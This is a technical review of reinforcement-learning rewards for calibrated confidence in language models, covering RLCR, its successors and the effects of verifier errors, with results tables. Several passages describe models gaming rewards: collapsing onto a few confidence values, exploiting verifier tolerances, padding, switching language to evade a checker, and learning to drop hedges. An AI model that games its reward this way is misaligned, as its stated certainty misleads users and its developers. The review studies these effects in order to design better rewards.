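Binary rewards can teach a model to be right more often, but not to say how sure it is. Damani and colleagues tested whether RLCR, their reward for correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence, could teach this without making answers worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that each depend on two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed.

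The researchers measured expected calibration error. To calculate it, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. They also trained a separate copy of the model on mathematics.

| Test | Accuracy, binary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, binary reward | Calibration error, RLCR |
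|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-paragraph questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Six other question sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after training on it | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Five other question sets, after training on mathematics | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Calibration improved greatly on the tasks the models had trained on, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of this improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the binary-trained model to reason about its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without such reasoning.

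An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. A model that always stated 80% confidence but was right 59% of the time would have that error. Damani and colleagues also found that their model could give high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

A developer can also get calibrated confidence by training a second model to predict whether the first one's answers are right. This gave a calibration error of 0.07 on the two-paragraph questions and 0.10 in mathematics, so RLCR has little or no calibration advantage on those tasks. RLCR's main benefits are that it needs only one model and that its confidence was slightly better calibrated on unfamiliar questions.

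### Confidence that settles on a few values

Low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence, because a model can achieve it by giving every answer the same confidence. Several studies from 2026 found a milder form of this problem after RLCR training.

According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models already favor a few high confidence values before training, and fewer than 5% of responses state a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that a model produces, so a model that almost never outputs "30%" has little chance to learn when 30% is right. RLCR training lowered the average calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the model still used the same few high values for both correct and incorrect answers.

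*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a 437-step RLCR-style run on a larger model, whose average confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The designers had done little tuning, so the result shows only that this kind of training doesn't automatically produce calibration.

In one run in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model's stated confidence settled at about 10% for hundreds of training steps while its accuracy improved, even though its written reasoning often expressed high confidence. The model had probably treated a scale from 0 to 100 as one from 0 to 10, and the low number may have earned more reward while the model was often wrong. Repeat runs didn't reproduce the problem.

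Confidence scores that take only a few values are less useful to someone who wants to accept only answers above a threshold. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that after RLCR training, only 15 thresholds in mathematics and 12 in programming would change which answers are accepted. In the same comparison, RLCR reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 68.2% in mathematics and from 58.1% to 55.3% in programming. Calibration rewards therefore do not always preserve accuracy as well as they did in Damani and colleagues' experiments.

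### Attempts to improve on RLCR

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the loss of accuracy comes from using one reward for both accuracy and calibration, because changes that improve one can conflict with changes that improve the other. Its method rewards the answer and the confidence statement separately. In the comparison in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, this method raised accuracy in mathematics to 72.2%, but its calibration error was 0.217, compared with 0.159 for RLCR.

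The shape of the penalty may be partly responsible. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, which averages the verdict on the answer with the accuracy of the whole group. Suppose the two parts have equal weight, the answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the group's accuracy is 60%. The target is then 0.8 if the answer is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Stating the median target, 0.8, minimizes the expected penalty, so an agent that maximizes this reward would be overconfident.

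*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* proposes calculating a model's confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens at a fixed place in the output, rather than having the model write a number. This value varies smoothly, so the training software can adjust it directly without waiting for the model to try a better number. The method produced 372 usable thresholds in mathematics and 932 in programming. Among the most confident half of the maths answers, 98.6% were right, compared with 95.2% for RLCR.

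*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which studies AI agents that use tools such as web search, finds a different weakness in RLCR. An answer given with 0% confidence earns a reward of 0 whether it is right or wrong. More generally, the rewards for right and wrong answers can overlap, which can push a model towards uninformative confidence on difficult data. The paper proposes keeping the two reward ranges separate.

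Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object that a model trained with RLCR states different confidence levels when it gives the same answer in different words. Their method drops stated confidence and instead has the model answer each question eight times, rewarding correct answers for agreeing with the others and incorrect ones for disagreeing. After training, a user can estimate the model's confidence from how strongly its answers agree. A Llama model trained this way had an average calibration error of 0.11 across four question sets, compared with 0.16 with RLCR.

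The user has to pay for several answers to each question, and somebody has to decide which answers agree. If one answer is "29%" and another is "about 30%", a strict comparison would count them as disagreeing and make an honest agent look less certain than it is.

These repairs make confidence more detailed or more consistent, but the model still learns from right-or-wrong labels, including any that reject honest approximations.

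### A rating from 0 to 10 that means probability

The verifier in *Calibrated Reasoning* reads a question with two candidate answers, explains its reasoning, and rates each answer from 0 to 10. Its training labels are only 0 or 1, and a rating of 7 expresses confidence that the answer is correct rather than how close the answer is to correct. If the label requires exactly 29%, a well-informed verifier should rate both "30%" and "raised deaths" near 0.

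The training data made this even more likely. The designers kept only maths problems with a single numerical answer and removed ambiguous ones, which left 628 questions. They also added programming problems. These choices made the labels reliable but gave the verifier little chance to learn how to treat rounding or hedges.

Training the verifier to use the whole rating scale was difficult. The designers chose a logarithmic reward because, they say, squared error often pushes ratings to the extremes. But in the second stage of training, the ratings bunched around 5. The designers responded by allowing longer reasoning, encouraging more varied outputs and removing the hardest problems. The finished verifier was still useful for choosing among answers. On one set of competition problems, it helped a larger model reach 77% accuracy with three quarters of the text that majority voting needed.

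### How verifier errors act in training

All of these rewards depend on verdicts that are sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, whose likelihood depends at most on whether the answer is right, from systematic errors, whose likelihood depends on another feature of the answer, such as its format.

Random errors multiply the learning signal by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Learning should therefore slow when J is between 0 and 1, stop when it is 0, and reverse when it is negative.

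Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of questions, which reduces J to 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% with clean verdicts. But J doesn't fully predict the outcome. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the verdicts were reversed, which gives a higher J of 0.4. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. In programming tasks with J at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts. This supports choosing a strict verifier when some error is unavoidable.

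Systematic errors are different because a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and built specific errors into the verifier. One version also accepted wrong answers within a set relative error. By about step 50, this verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all answers earned a reward of 1 and the model had little to learn from. The model's accuracy stopped improving at a lower level than with a clean verifier.

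Training could collapse when errors were asymmetric around the true value, even though the symmetric version made more errors overall. This is plausibly because a symmetric tolerance still makes the true value the safest target, while a one-sided tolerance makes it safer to aim too high or too low. A designer who sets a different range for each question should therefore check that the reference value is near the middle of each range.

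These results support exact matching for arithmetic, where a near miss is a mistake. They are less relevant to a trial result with a margin of error, because if a model stops improving at answers like "about 30%", those answers may already be precise enough for the reader.

### Would training remove "about" and "probably"?

In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected every correct answer that contained a common marker for displayed formulas. The model first stopped using the marker, then learned the arithmetic almost as well as with a clean verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe similar cases, including the model that switched to Chinese when its checker rejected English.

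These experiments don't involve rounding or hedging, but we can reasonably infer that a verifier that always rejects rounded or hedged answers would teach a model to stop rounding and hedging. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and says "29%" four times and "about 29%" four times. If the verifier accepts only the first form, GRPO gives the accepted answers an advantage of +1 and the rejected ones −1. All eight answers contain the same number, so this group can only teach the model to drop "about".

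A formula marker carries no information about the world, so a model can drop it without loss. But "about" indicates how precisely the speaker knows the figure. A developer who tracked only accuracy would see the model recover in both cases, and would easily miss that, without "about", it now stated remembered figures and rough guesses in the same way.

The inference has limits. If all eight answers contained "about", they would all earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. A verifier that deletes hedges before judging would not directly discourage hedging, and Chen and colleagues' verifier might encourage it, because "may have cut deaths" is hard to contradict. A penalty for drifting from the original model would also slow the change.

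### The reward designs side by side

In the table, "by half" stands for directionally correct claims. The entries for the three kinds of claim follow mostly from each design's rules, because none of these experiments reported separate results for such claims.

| Design | What it rewards | How it is gamed or fails | "About 30%" | "Probably cut deaths" | "By half" | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
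| Binary match with a reference | An answer equal to the reference or within a tolerance | Guessing, or settling for near misses if the tolerance is wide | Passes if the tolerance and format rules allow it | Fails if the question needs a number | Fails | Yang: better than credit for form on three of four tests |
| Binary check for contradictions | A response that the evidence doesn't contradict | Very short or vague answers | Depends on the verifier, since no rule covers rounding | Usually passes | The whole response fails | Chen and colleagues: fewer false claims and almost no loss of chat quality |
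| Share of claims supported | A high proportion of supported claims | Padding with irrelevant or obvious truths | Depends on whether the tool keeps "about" | The tool may delete the hedge | Costs one claim | Chen and colleagues: fewer false claims but a large loss of chat quality |
| Partial credit for form | A correct answer, plus units and formatting | Neatly written wrong answers | A near miss can earn less than a distant one | No credit for the hedge | No credit for direction | Yang: worse than binary on three of four tests |
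| RLCR | A correct answer and accurate confidence | Using a few confidence values for everything | Confidence predicts whether the label accepts it | Rewards a stated number, not the word | Fails, but low confidence limits the penalty | Damani and colleagues: large gains in calibration, with mixed results in later studies |
| 0-to-10 verifier with 0/1 labels | Ratings that predict the label | Ratings bunch in the middle | Should rate near 0 if the label is strict | Absent from the maths training data | Should rate near 0 | *Calibrated Reasoning*: useful for choosing among answers to maths problems |
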